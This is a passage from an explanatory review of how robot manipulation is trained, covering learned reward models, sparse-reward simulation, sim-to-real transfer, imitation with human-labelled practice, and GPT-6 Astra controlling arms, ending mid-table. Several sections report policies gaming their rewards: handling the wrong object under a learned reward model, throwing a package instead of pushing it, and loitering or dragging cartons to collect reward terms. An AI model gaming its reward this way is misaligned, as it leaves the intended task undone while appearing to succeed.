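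The leading models are good at telling a finished task from a failed one. Given a successful and an unsuccessful attempt, Flora and GPT-6.1 Sol each gave the successful one the higher final score about 90% of the time. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots and also found final scores useful. When attempts at a task differed in how much the robot had completed, the attempt with the highest final score from Flora or GPT-6.1 Sol was the most complete one in at least three quarters of cases, compared with fewer than half for random choice.

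Instructions that almost match the video are harder to reject. Liu and colleagues kept the video of a successful attempt and changed one detail of the instruction, such as the object or where it should go. Flora scored the true instruction above all four altered ones in 70% of cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 47%. *Robo-Dopamine*'s models did so in 3% or less, often returning the same score for both instructions, probably because they relied on the example of the task they were given. Liang and colleagues found a similar weakness in general-purpose models, which detected a dropped object fairly often but barely responded when the robot put an object in the wrong place, which looks like progress if the instruction is ignored.

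In some near misses, the robot does the work poorly. *Position* (2026), which argues that reward models need more examples of bad behaviour, describes a robot that seems to make steady progress while spilling nuts outside the plate. All the reward models tested gave it high scores. On tool-use tasks, they identified the better of two attempts only 52% to 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

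No model in Liang and colleagues' tests reliably detected when a robot lost progress. When GPT-6.1 Sol received the frames in order, 74% of the losses it flagged were real, but it detected only 24% of all losses. The second-generation *Robo-Dopamine* model with 4 billion parameters, using several cameras, detected 57%, but only 22% of the losses it flagged were real. In one video, a robot returning books knocked over the whole shelf. Five of nine models lowered their scores, and two ended with higher scores than before the accident.

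GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 96 out of 100 when Liu and colleagues played videos of successful attempts forwards and then backwards. The benchmarks used different prompts and videos, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, a model that can follow a rewound video may not recognise a real accident.

Long tasks test a model's memory. When a task repeatedly returned to similar-looking scenes, Robometer's agreement with the true order of events fell from 86 to 2, where 100 is perfect. The larger version of TOPReward scored 91 on this test but only 25 on the videos that ran forwards and then backwards, apparently because its progress estimate rises over time whatever the robot does. Flora and GPT-6.1 Sol did well on both tests. Every model did poorly at tracking recovery from mistakes, with a highest pass rate of 39%. To pass, a model's progress estimate had to fall after an error, rise during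 an attempt to fix it, and then rise or fall depending on whether the fix had worked.

With new lighting, backgrounds and clutter, Flora and GPT-6.1 Sol still recognised success about as well as before, but ProcVLM, a smaller model that had adapted to each task from one demonstration, dropped from 83% to 72%. With a different robot, even the leading models became worse at tracking long tasks. Hiding the decisive part of the scene from the camera made nearly every model in Liang and colleagues' tests less accurate. None of the models could report that the evidence was insufficient, so a robot that trains with one receives a number even when the camera can't show what the model needs to judge.

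### Accurate scores that train poor policies

A model that accurately judges which attempts succeeded may still not help a robot learn. *Event2Reward* (2026) trained a model to choose between successful and failed attempts, and it chose correctly about 98% of the time on four tasks. Robots trained on those tasks with its progress scores as a shaping reward averaged 19.4%, measured as the area under the evaluation curve. With a version that had learned how moments within an attempt relate to each other, the average was 36.7%. A model needs only one good judgement at the end to rank finished attempts, but its score must change in the right direction throughout an attempt to work as a shaping reward.

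RoboReward shows the same split. In Liang and colleagues' tests, it was among the best at identifying completed attempts, but its score stayed the same in about three quarters of the moments when the true progress changed. This isn't a problem if the reward is given only once, at the end, as in Lee and colleagues' robot trials, but it helps explain why RoboReward did badly as a step-by-step reward in the two later comparisons.

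Choosing among recorded attempts also gives the robot less opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors, because the model scores a fixed set of videos. *ARS* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used an untuned vision-language model in this way. One copy of the model proposes a timeline of events, and another checks and corrects the timeline before estimating progress. A real robot then learned from recordings of mixed quality to fasten several screws in a replica of a washing-machine assembly line.

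When the robot trains against the reward model, its behaviour shifts towards whatever scores well. *CriticHack* found more wrong-object failures with Robometer than with the true reward, and a similar increase in three further training runs with RoboReward. The success rate also rose in those runs. Many attempts that would once have simply failed now succeeded, but in others the robot confidently handled the wrong object. A team that tracked only the success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-object failures.

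## Manipulation trained in simulation with a free reward

A simulator can compute the reward for putting a peg in a hole as easily as the reward for walking. If measuring the reward were the only obstacle to learning manipulation, robots in simulation should learn to handle objects with little difficulty.

Reinforcement learning in large simulations has been very successful for locomotion but less so for manipulation, according to *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek et al., 2026). The paper attributes the gap to poor exploration: the robot keeps revisiting a narrow range of states, so adding more simulated robots soon stops helping.

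In *Play2Perfect*, Lum, Kedia and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm with a five-fingered hand from scratch on assembly tasks such as inserting a T-shaped peg and screwing in a furniture leg. They tried a reward for success alone and a dense reward for grasping, lifting and following a path to the target. The simulator computed both exactly, but the arm had not succeeded once after 24 hours of training with either reward.

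### Twenty assembly tasks with one reward

In October 2026, Zhang, Akinola and colleagues at NVIDIA and the University of Washington largely overcame this obstacle in simulation. Their paper, *AlphaNIST*, trained a simulated arm with a two-fingered gripper on a standard test board from NIST, the US standards institute. The board has 20 tasks, which include putting pegs into holes, meshing gears, plugging in connectors and threading nuts. Some parts are 4 mm across, and some fit with no clearance.

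The arm receives a reward of 1 when the part is within 1 mm of its fully assembled position, and the attempt then ends. The arm gets no reward for partial progress. A small penalty discourages large commands, fast joint movements and high torques. The rule is the same for all 20 tasks.

An untrained arm would almost never thread a nut by chance, so the choice of starting states matters a great deal. The program stores starting states in which the part is lying loose, in the gripper, near its hole or already partly assembled. According to the project page for *AlphaNIST*, the nearly finished states let the robot practise the end of a task before it can do the whole task. The idea comes from Yin and colleagues, whose simulated robots first learned to succeed from nearly finished states and later from anywhere in the workspace.

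The program also chooses which states to practise most. It gives each one the weight

w = ε + √(p(1 − p)),

where p is the share of recent attempts from that state that succeeded, and ε is a small constant that keeps every state in use. The square root is 0.5 for a state the policy solves half the time, and about 0.1 for one it solves 1% or 99% of the time. The first state therefore gets about five times as much practice.

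*A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) introduced this kind of sampling. Using it with about a million simulated arms, a policy learned to thread a nut onto a bolt with 70% success, compared with 6% when the program picked starting states at random. The reward was exact in both cases. The sampling also helped a simulated four-legged robot on 13 kinds of difficult terrain, with 73% success compared with 54% for an earlier sampling method.

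Zhang and colleagues compared one policy that learned all 20 tasks with 20 policies that learned one task each. They trained both kinds with the success-or-failure reward, and again with extra rewards for guidance. The table shows average success during training.

| | Success-or-failure reward | With added guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One shared policy | 98.2% | 17.8% |
| Separate policies | 81.4% | 78.3% |

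With the plain reward, the separate policies rarely succeeded at threading a 4 mm nut or inserting a 4 mm peg or rod. They had trouble picking up such small parts from the table. The shared policy solved each of these three tasks more than 98% of the time, apparently because practice with larger parts helped. It also needed 410 hours of GPU time, compared with 16,100 for the 20 separate policies together.

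Even so, the shared policy needed a lot of practice. About 64,000 simulated arms each took 32 steps per round for 25,000 rounds, or roughly 50 billion steps in total. That is more than 60 years of continuous movement for one arm, whereas Rudin and colleagues' walking policy needed the equivalent of 34 days. The comparison is loose because AlphaNIST covers 20 tasks and gives no reward for partial progress.

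Zhang and colleagues also trained policies to assemble several parts in one attempt, with a reward only when every part was in place. The success rate fell gradually from 99% with one part to 84% with ten, which is the rate ten independent assemblies would give if each had a 98.3% chance of success. The robot had to work out the assembly order itself. In one run it pulled a distant USB connector closer, assembled a rod, and then came back to plug in the connector.

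All of AlphaNIST's results come from simulation, and nobody has reported running its policies on a physical robot. The success rates include attempts that began with the part already in the gripper or partly assembled. The simulated arm obeys the speed and torque limits of a real one, but the tests did not cover camera errors, delays or mistakes in the simulated contact forces.

### Why added guidance made training worse

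The guidance consisted of two small extra rewards, one for keeping the gripper near the centre of the part and one for turning the part to its final orientation. Zhang and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that these rewards may favour different partial solutions for different shapes, while full assembly means the same thing for every part.

Such a conflict could arise with the 8 mm peg. With the plain reward, the shared policy learned to put down a peg held by the middle and pick it up again near one end, which left more of the peg free to go into the hole. The reward for staying near the centre discourages this change of grip. It would do less harm with a gear, which the gripper can hold close to its centre throughout.

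Guidance did not hurt every policy, however. The separate policies did slightly worse on average with it, but their worst result was 45%, on the 4 mm nut, a task where the plain reward had almost never worked. Yin and colleagues also used rewards for reaching the object and moving it towards the goal, and their policies learned well when trained on one task at a time.

More training also reduced the harm from guidance. Trained with 256,000 simulated arms, the shared policy reached 77.4% with guidance and 97.4% without it in a separate simulated test. The 17.8% result therefore reflects one pair of hints at one scale of training, and does not show that dense rewards are generally bad for manipulation.

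### From simulation to real hands

Policies trained in simulation were controlling real robot hands well before AlphaNIST. OpenAI trained a five-fingered hand to turn a block in 2018 and to manipulate a Rubik's Cube in 2019. The course slides *ESE6510 Fall25 Intro sim2real* (2025) credit the 2019 project with popularising a method that varies the simulated physics and adjusts the range of variation so that the policy neither succeeds nor fails too often. AlphaNIST's sampling similarly favours half-solved states. Chen and colleagues' *Visual Dexterity* hand followed in 2022.

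Manipulation usually needs an extra training stage before it can move to a real robot. *From walking to flipping* (2026), the humanoid company Menlo's account of its own work, explains why. Unlike walking on flat ground, flipping a carton depends on the position of an object. Generating camera images for thousands of simulated robots during reinforcement learning takes too much memory. Many teams therefore use the teacher-and-student method, giving the teacher exact object positions and the student camera images.

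Two groups of experiments in 2026 tested such students on real arms without further training. The table compares each student's success in simulation and on hardware.

| Study | Task | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Insert a peg | 55% | 85% |
| Yin and colleagues | Screw in a table leg | 44% | 56% |
| Yin and colleagues | Insert a drawer | 84% | 15% |
| *A Balanced Data Diet* | Mesh a gear | 96% | 94% |
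| *A Balanced Data Diet* | Insert a rod | 93% | 61% |
| *A Balanced Data Diet* | Thread a nut | 89% | 37.5% |

The gear task transferred almost perfectly, while success with the nut fell by more than half. Threading the nut takes about six and a half turns, so the robot has many chances to tilt or jam it. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the drawer was the best task in simulation and the worst on hardware, and the peg did better on hardware than in simulation. A simulator's success rate can therefore be a poor guide to which policy will work on hardware, even though the simulator measures success exactly.

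Many of the real-world successes came after several tries. The robot threaded the nut on its first try in only 12.5% of attempts, and it averaged about one success every four minutes, including resets. Still, Yin and colleagues' policies did much better than policies trained by imitation on 100 real demonstrations, which succeeded about 2% of the time.

Lum and colleagues transferred assembly skills from simulation to a physical five-fingered hand. Training from scratch had failed, so they first trained the simulated hand to move blocks and cylinders of many sizes into random positions and orientations. They then trained it on each assembly task, with rewards only for reaching the final position and a few positions on the way. It learned the tasks in two to five hours.

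The real hand inserted the T-shaped peg in all ten trials when the hole was 10 mm larger than the peg, in nine when it was 2 mm larger, and in six when it was 0.5 mm larger. It completed both steps of a beam assembly in 12 of 20 trials, and inserted and screwed in a furniture leg in 5 of 10. A version trained only on the blocks and cylinders never succeeded at the 0.5 mm clearance.

Training in simulation removed the need to measure a reward, but the robot still had to measure where the parts were. This system used a separate program to track them with a camera and give their positions to the policy, instead of a student that works directly from images. Lum and colleagues made the beam parts three times their original size, partly so that the camera could still track them when the hand blocked its view. The system failed in 18 of its 60 trials, dropping the part in eight, running out of time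 in six and losing track of the part in four.

### What people still have to build

Younghyo Park, whose notes compared hands and legs, has argued that preparing a simulation is the main bottleneck. *Position: Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* (Park, Margolis and Agrawal, 2024) uses the term "environment shaping" for all the changes people make to a task so that a robot can learn it. These include changes to the reward, but also to the starting states, the policy's inputs, the kind of commands it outputs and the rules for ending an attempt early.

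Park and his co-authors removed one of these aids at a time from standard simulated tasks. The table shows the final scores for a robot hand and a humanoid. The two columns use different scales, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Training set-up | Robot hand | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| All aids in place | 38,777 | 7,554 |
| Sparse reward | 0 | 5,237 |
| Always the same starting state | 0 | 5,735 |
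| No early ending of attempts | 0 | 705 |
| Unprocessed observations | 2,114 | 0 |
| Direct control of motor torques | 21,530 | 67 |

The hand learned nothing with a sparse reward, but it also learned nothing when every attempt began in the same state. Both changes hurt the humanoid less, but it failed almost completely when it had to control its motors directly. But legged robots do not always depend less on a good reward. ANYmal's score on a walking task fell from −45 to −2,789 when the reward became sparse.

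AlphaNIST removed much of the labour of writing rewards by using one rule for all 20 tasks. But people still had to model every part, define its final position and set up the program that generates starting states. Yin and colleagues made the last job easier, so that a designer specifies only the object to move, its goal positions and the robot's workspace. Their program then finds about 1,000 ways to grasp the object, nudges the object out of its finished position to create partly assembled states, and rejects physically impossible states.

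This method assumes the task is to move one rigid object to a goal. Yin and colleagues note that the program may not find enough different grasps for objects with complicated shapes, and that tasks for two arms or a many-fingered hand would be harder still. To assemble a table with four legs, they trained a separate policy for each leg and wrote a script to switch between the policies.

Generating states at random is not always enough either. In one task from *Combining Constrained Sampling and Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation* (2026), a robot must hold a sphere between its limbs. Random sampling worked poorly, presumably because it rarely produced states where the robot was already holding the sphere still. A method that searched for states meeting such physical conditions did much better.

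Writing the reward can also take a lot of work when a task can't be defined by one final position. Menlo had taught its humanoid to walk in simulation and wanted to teach a two-armed robot to flip cartons on a moving conveyor belt. It kept the learning algorithm, network size and number of simulated robots, but had to change the reward completely.

The first policy kept the robot next to the carton, where it collected the reward for being close. After the team fixed that, the next policy made the robot shove the carton over without grasping it, and the one after that made it drag the carton slowly along the belt to collect rewards for progress. Within a week the reward had 18 terms, and the robot still could not flip a carton cleanly, even though the simulator provided the carton's exact position throughout.

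Menlo then rewrote the reward as a sequence of stages. The robot gets a reward for moving closer to a good grasp and loses it for moving away, so waiting beside the carton earns nothing. Once the robot has a secure grasp, the grasping reward switches off permanently and a reward for rotating the carton switches on. Each stage also has a completion bonus, which the robot can get only once. The team added a small reward for motion similar to a single recorded demonstration. The robot now flips cartons in simulation, but Menlo has not yet tested it on hardware.

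### Language models that write the reward

A language model can do some of this work by writing the reward as code. Eureka, a 2023 system, started this line of research, according to *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026). The model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions. The system trains a policy with each, keeps the best, and gives the model statistics about the rewards so it can improve them. Unlike a vision-language model that scores videos during training, the finished code reads exact positions from the simulator and runs very quickly.

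Eureka's rewards often match or beat those written by experts, but the statistics do not show how the robot completed the task. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues instructed a simulated humanoid to walk behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package to the target. The benchmark counted this as a success because it checked only where the package ended up.

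Their own system, the Reward Design Agent, adds a vision-language model that evaluates videos of the trained policies. It first breaks the instruction into steps, such as standing behind the package and keeping contact with it. It then scores each step, describes what went wrong and rewrites the steps and the reward code. After five rounds, the humanoid pushed the package as instructed. In tests on 12 simulated tabletop tasks, it was also the only system whose policy learned to plug in a charger.

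The search depends on simulation because it requires more practice than a physical robot could do. For each tabletop task, the system trained four policies in each of the five rounds, with 50 million steps per policy, or a billion steps in total.

The published version, *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the new system completes some tasks less often than Eureka. The new system's score for following instructions is itself an estimate by a vision-language model, GPT-4.1, which graded five videos of each policy. However, a different model, GPT-5, wrote the rewards.

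Language models have begun to build the rest of the simulation. *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* (O'Shei, 2026) describes research by Kaiyuan Chen, Shuangyu Xie and others in which coding agents set up the scene and write the rewards for complex tasks, without demonstrations. O'Shei suggests that for a task such as dropping a syringe into a disposal box, an agent could vary the shape of the box and rewrite the reward whenever the arm fails. But the robot would learn to succeed under the simulation's assumptions, which may not match the friction, loose gears and noisy sensors of a real machine.

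### Rebuilding real scenes in simulation

Another way to prepare a simulation is to copy a real scene. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (July 2026) described a system that records a robot, its surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task, then rebuilds them as an interactive simulation. It creates many variations by changing the lighting, clutter, object positions, camera angles and physics. A policy practises in these variations before it runs on the real robot.

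World Labs reports that policies trained entirely in its simulations have worked on several types of real robot, and that simulated tests predicted which policies would do better on hardware. The second claim matters because Yin and colleagues' tasks were ranked so badly by their simulated scores. In one demonstration, a real and a simulated robot made the same sequence of movements to pack a box, and the objects moved in much the same way. However, World Labs is reporting on its own product.

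In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects this approach to win. He argues that general-purpose robot models, most of which now learn by imitation, are not reliable enough and that people cannot keep correcting them for every new task. In his account, language models had a similar problem. Training on human-written text made them fluent but often confidently wrong, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made them much more reliable at mathematics and programming. He therefore proposes that robots learn first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning in traditional simulations that reconstruct real scenes.

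The analogy depends on how well the simulation matches reality. A sum that has been checked is correct wherever someone uses it, but a simulator can correctly detect that a nut is on its bolt even if the same movements would fail to thread a real one, as the hardware tests in *A Balanced Data Diet* showed.

Rebuilding a scene in simulation also requires measuring the real one. A camera can record the shape of a closed bottle but may not show how much liquid is inside, and it cannot directly measure the friction between the bottle and a gripper. World Labs acknowledges that shape, weight and friction can be uncertain, that real cameras and robots may differ from their specifications, and that cables, packaging and tools bend in ways that simple models do not capture.

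A team needs these measurements before training instead of after every attempt, so it can spend more time on them. It can also vary the uncertain weights and frictions during training, as teams do for walking robots. But *ESE6510 Fall25 Intro sim2real* warns that varying them over wide ranges takes more computing time and can make it hard for the policy to learn at all.

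## Demonstrations and human judgement in place of a written reward

Rebuilding a scene in simulation and measuring success on a real robot both take a lot of work. Most current manipulation systems avoid both at first by using imitation learning, usually from demonstrations that a person records by steering the robot's arms remotely (teleoperation). Nobody has to write a rule for what counts as a folded shirt, because the demonstrator stops when the shirt is folded.

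### Copying actions instead of scoring outcomes

A demonstration records what the robot's sensors picked up at each step, o_t, and what the person made the robot do, a_t. Training adjusts the policy π to make the recorded actions more probable, by minimising

L = −Σ log π(a_t | o_t).

If the policy gives the person's action a probability of 0.5, that step adds 0.69 to L, compared with 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. L doesn't depend on whether the shirt ends up folded, so nobody has to measure the outcome and the policy has no reward to exploit. The policy also gets a target for every step, so the robot doesn't have to find a successful sequence by chance, as it would with a sparse reward.

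Many recent systems train a vision-language-action model (VLA) this way. A VLA resembles a vision-language model but outputs robot movements instead of text. Developers first train it on demonstrations of many tasks, often from several types of robot, and then fine-tune it (train it further) for the task they need. Fine-tuning can be essential. In ETHRC's *GR00T N1.6*, a test of an NVIDIA model on a simulated robot, the general version picked up a drinks can in none of 20 trials, while the version fine-tuned on demonstrations succeeded in all 20.

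The main drawback is the human time required. Training a robot to perform a single action can take dozens or even hundreds of hours, according to *Robot, Teach Thyself!* in Communications of the ACM. For a general model, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) started with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations in *π∗0.6*.

Many hours of demonstrations don't guarantee a reliable policy. In *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a VLA on 10.7 hours of recordings in which people controlled a two-armed robot to sort LEGO bricks. The policy sorted only 54% of the bricks within the time limit. The recorded bricks were larger than the ones it had to sort, so copying the demonstrated grasp often left the gripper too loose.

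### Why copying leaves errors and limits speed

Demonstrations mostly show situations that a skilled person gets into. A small error can take the robot into a situation that none of them show, where its next action is likely to be worse. Suppose an attempt lasts 1,000 steps, about half a minute at 30 steps a second, and at each step the robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going off course. If it recovered immediately, it would spend an average of 0.1 steps per attempt off course. If it never recovers, the average is about

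εT²/2 = 0.0001 × 1,000²/2 = 50 steps,

where ε is the chance of an error at each step and T is the number of steps. Doubling the length of the task quadruples this figure.

Human corrections reduce the problem. A person watches the robot, takes over when it goes wrong and steers it back. The team adds these corrections to the training data, which gives the policy examples that start from its own mistakes. According to Vedder, robot-learning laboratories now base the later stages of training on this method, known as DAgger.

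Copying also ties the robot to the demonstrator's pace. Playing the learned movements back faster works only up to a point. Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend*, a company report from June 2026, gives the example of a gripper that can close only so fast, so at too high a playback speed the arm starts to pull away before the fingers have closed. Human corrections don't solve this either. Amin and colleagues point out that taking over from the robot disrupts its work, that even experts' corrections vary in quality, and that corrections can't improve subtle features such as overall speed.

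A policy trained only on good examples also has little information about what to avoid. Kumar notes in *Advancing Robot Intelligence with Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning can use bad attempts as well as good ones. Many teams therefore train a usable policy by imitation and then improve it with reinforcement learning, as Kober and Peters did with ball-in-a-cup. The reinforcement learning stage still needs a reward, but a person can supply it by judging finished attempts.

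### π∗0.6: one success label per attempt

Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose models for robots, applied this two-stage approach to folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. Its model, π∗0.6, controls two arms using three cameras. After fine-tuning on demonstrations, the robot practises the task, and a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. An expert can also take over mid-attempt to correct a mistake.

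A program turns the label into a reward for every step:

- −1 for each step before the last;
- 0 for the last step if the attempt succeeded;
- −C for the last step if it failed, where C is a large constant.

Suppose the robot folds a shirt in 3,000 steps, or one minute at 50 steps a second. From step 1,000 onwards, the rewards add up to −2,000, which is minus the number of steps left. If the attempt had failed at step 3,000 and C were 10,000, the total would have been −12,000.

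A second network, the value function, learns to predict this total from the camera images and the instruction. Nobody labels individual moments. But if attempts with a twisted sleeve usually fail, images of twisted sleeves come with low totals in the training data, and the prediction drops as soon as a sleeve twists. In this way, the single label at the end affects the score of the moment when the attempt went wrong. (Amin and colleagues scale the predictions to between −1 and 0, because some tasks take much longer than others.)

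The program then calculates the advantage of each action, which compares the next N steps with what the value function predicted:

A_t = (r_t + … + r_{t+N−1}) + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t),

where r is the reward and V the predicted total. If the prediction rises from −2,000 to −1,900 over 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 1,900 + 2,000 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of its expected pace. If a sleeve twists and the prediction falls to −2,600, the advantage is −650.

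Actions with an advantage above a threshold get the text "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always count as positive. The VLA then learns to copy all the actions, including those from failed attempts, with this text as an extra input. When the robot runs, the input always contains the positive text, so the model produces the kind of action that went better than expected. The team can repeat the cycle of practice, labelling and retraining.

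Amin and colleagues measured throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, with human raters judging success. Compared with the version that had learned these tasks from demonstrations, practice more than doubled throughput on espresso and varied laundry and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry, which they tested with button-up shirts. In a longer run, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

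Practice on the boxes consisted of two rounds, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. Each round would take 160 robot hours if every attempt lasted ten minutes. Throughput fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections raised throughput by 50%.

In another experiment, the robot often folded a T-shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, it folded the shirt properly 97% of the time. The people labelling the attempts could mark a wrong fold as a failure, so nobody had to write a reward term for collars or build a collar detector.

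Two established learning algorithms used the same laundry data but struggled to improve on the version trained from demonstrations, so labels alone did not guarantee these gains. The system still depended on people to label attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene.

### KinetIQ Ascend

The London company Humanoid also starts with imitation, then trains its two-armed robots on physical hardware around the clock. All the results below are the company's own figures. The robot receives a reward for completing the task and a penalty for mistakes that are easy to detect, such as a missed grasp. Discounting already makes quicker successes worth more, so the reward needs no separate term for speed. If the force at the wrist passes a safety limit, the attempt ends without the completion reward.

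| Task | Robot time | Success rate | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving bearing rings to a conveyor | 5 days | 60% to 67% of grasps | 291 to 412 rings an hour |
| Handing a bottle to a person | 3 days | 80% to 98% | Up 85% |
| Lifting a tote with both arms | 4 days | 78% to 99% | 122 to 279 totes an hour |

On the ring task, only picking needed practice, and the team could detect a successful pick automatically. The robot could still put the rings on the conveyor, a skill it had learned from demonstrations. Practice with water bottles also raised throughput on snack cans by 40% and on small soft bags by 13%, although the robot had not practised with either during reinforcement learning.

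To exceed the demonstrators' speed, Humanoid increased the playback speed in stages. In one run, a 25% increase cut the average reward from about 0.8 to 0.4. The robot recovered with practice, and the team then raised the speed to 1.5 times the original. Going straight to that speed produced very poor results.

The reward can rise even when the robot hasn't learned anything. In one of Humanoid's runs, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75. But the team had also used the original policy in about a tenth of the attempts, and its reward rose just as much, because something in the surroundings had made the task easier. The gains in the table are measured against an unchanged policy running over the same period.

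Humanoid aims for 99.9% success and expects to reach it with more robot time. This is an extrapolation from its simulated runs, which reach 100%, and its real runs, which have followed the same curve so far. Confirming 99.9% success with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 consecutive attempts without a failure, or about 11 hours of lifting totes at the robot's final pace.

### FIND and PARTS: practice with fewer human labels

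A vision-language model can take over some of the labelling. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system, FIND, around eight tabletop tasks, such as putting a cube in a bowl, opening a drawer and hanging up a mug. The tasks come in opposite pairs, so the end of one can be the start of another. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, identifies which tasks are possible given the current state of the table. The program chooses among these, favouring those the robot has recently done worst at. The model then compares images from before and after the attempt and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

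The robot starts with a VLA fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations of each task. During practice, the VLA stays unchanged while a small second network learns to adjust its movements. The robot uses an adjusted movement only when a learned estimate of future reward is higher for it than for the original movement.

In one representative run, the robot made 456 attempts in six hours. People gave no rewards, but they had to rearrange the scene 30 times, mostly because the robot had dropped something in an awkward position. Across five runs, average success as judged by people rose from 55% to 71.9%. The final rate based on Terra's labels was 70.4%. If the robot had learned to exploit Terra's mistakes, the rate based on its labels would probably have been well above the human one.

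Terra had also judged all 100 test pairs correctly. But the outcomes of these tasks are easy to see on camera, such as whether a drawer is open or a cube is in a bowl. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach also relies on reversible tasks and a starting policy that can already attempt them.

Su and colleagues worked on longer tasks, where a reward given only at the end arrives too rarely to be much use. If a task has three stages with success rates of 80%, 40% and 30%, the robot completes all three in 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 9.6% of attempts. Their system, PARTS, gives a separate reward for each weak stage. A person identifies these stages and defines success for each, and AI coding agents write programs that check for it. As in FIND, the VLA stays unchanged while small networks learn to adjust its movements.

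For the LEGO bricks, the weak stage was grasping. The program gave a reward if the brick rose at least 5 cm and stayed in the gripper for a second. It checked this using the arm's height and camera images. The robot could adjust only how far the gripper opened or closed. After 17 minutes of practice, it sorted 82% of the bricks in time, up from 54%.

The second task was to move a cable from one router to another. After 29 minutes of practice, PARTS raised the starting policy's success from 10 of 20 trials to 19 and cut the average time for a successful attempt from 35.8 to 20.1 seconds. Three other methods used the same amount of robot practice time, with a person judging the result at the end. With two of them, the robot practised the whole task and succeeded in 4 and 13 trials. With the third, it practised only from a point in each attempt that a person chose, and succeeded in 14. Because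 each method had only 20 trials, PARTS' lead over the best of these could be due to chance, but its gain over the starting policy is much harder to explain by chance.

The hardest task was to put two earbuds into their charging case. On camera, a properly seated earbud looks the same as one just resting on the case, so a person had to check the program's labels. The earbud success rate quadrupled. Su and colleagues report an overall rise from 32% to 61% on the two-armed robot, which appears to be the average of earbud success and the share of LEGO bricks sorted. If so, earbud success rose from 10% to 40%.

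The practice times exclude resets and pauses for computation. They also exclude the demonstrations, which came to 10.7 hours for the LEGO bricks, 8.5 hours for the earbuds and 100 recordings for the cable. Much of this material came from a public collection, so the team recorded only 32 minutes of its own for the earbuds.

### What learned manipulation could do in late 2026

Learned manipulation improved quickly in 2025 and 2026. It was most reliable on a single task, such as assembling boxes or lifting totes, that the robot had practised in a familiar place. Robots were also doing longer stretches of factory work. According to Humanoid's review of 2025, robots from its competitor Figure handled more than 90,000 parts at a BMW plant in over 1,250 hours of operation, although the count does not show how often the robots failed.

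Robots were less dependable in unfamiliar places. For *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), Quanta Magazine asked researchers behind two leading humanoids, Atlas and Digit, whether a humanoid could handle any stairs or doorway. One researcher answered "Not reliably", and the other did not consider the problem fully solved.

The biggest change for unfamiliar tasks came on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that can control robot arms without any training on the task. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how it used a cheap arm and a set of brushes to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and achieved impressive results after five tries.

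Astra's success depends heavily on how much precision the task requires. It put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes a test by the data company Toloka in which Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts at a harder object-selection task, compared with 30% for conventional control software.

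In the block and puzzle tests, Astra chose where the robot's hand should go, and ordinary software worked out the joint angles. Astra was too slow to control a walking four-legged robot directly, at 50 commands a second, and lasted only five seconds. Anthropic's tests of general models showed a similar pattern. The models mostly failed when they controlled the joints themselves, but they could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks by supervising a controller that had already learned to move the robot.

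Astra is also too slow and expensive for production lines. A single decision took 18.56 seconds in one test, according to 虎嗅网's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026). Putting a pen in a holder took four hours and cost $55. A loading station at BMW has a 37-second cycle, which would allow only about two such decisions.

Some teams therefore combine Astra with a faster robot policy. When Astra checked the actions that a VLA proposed, the VLA's success rate rose from 5.83% to 25.83% without further training. In a broader evaluation, Astra and the VLA π0.5 together succeeded in 48% of attempts on part of the RoboDojo benchmark, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026). Both results are useful, but neither is close to the reliability a factory needs.

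Astra still depends on demonstrations. 新浪科技's *看一遍就会，三星&上交提出RoboICL新方法，GPT-6 Astra多项机器人操控评测全面领先* (2026) describes RoboICL, a method that gives Astra a few demonstrations of the task while it controls the robot, without changing the model. Vedder attributes Astra's skill to pretraining that included first-person videos of people and recordings of teleoperated robots, although press reports say the model had no special robot training.

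## Does the reward explain the gap between locomotion and manipulation?

Most of the manipulation systems in the previous section began by copying people, whereas the best walking robots learned from a reward in simulation. That contrast seems to support the view that the reward held manipulation back. This section first establishes how large the gap was and how much of it remains, then tests that view.

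### The gap in 2024 and since

The 2024 survey by Tang and colleagues grades robots trained with deep reinforcement learning on six levels of real-world success:

| Level | Where the policy has worked |
|---|---|
| 0 | Only in simulation |
| 1 | In limited laboratory conditions |
| 2 | In varied laboratory conditions |
| 3 | In confined real-world conditions |
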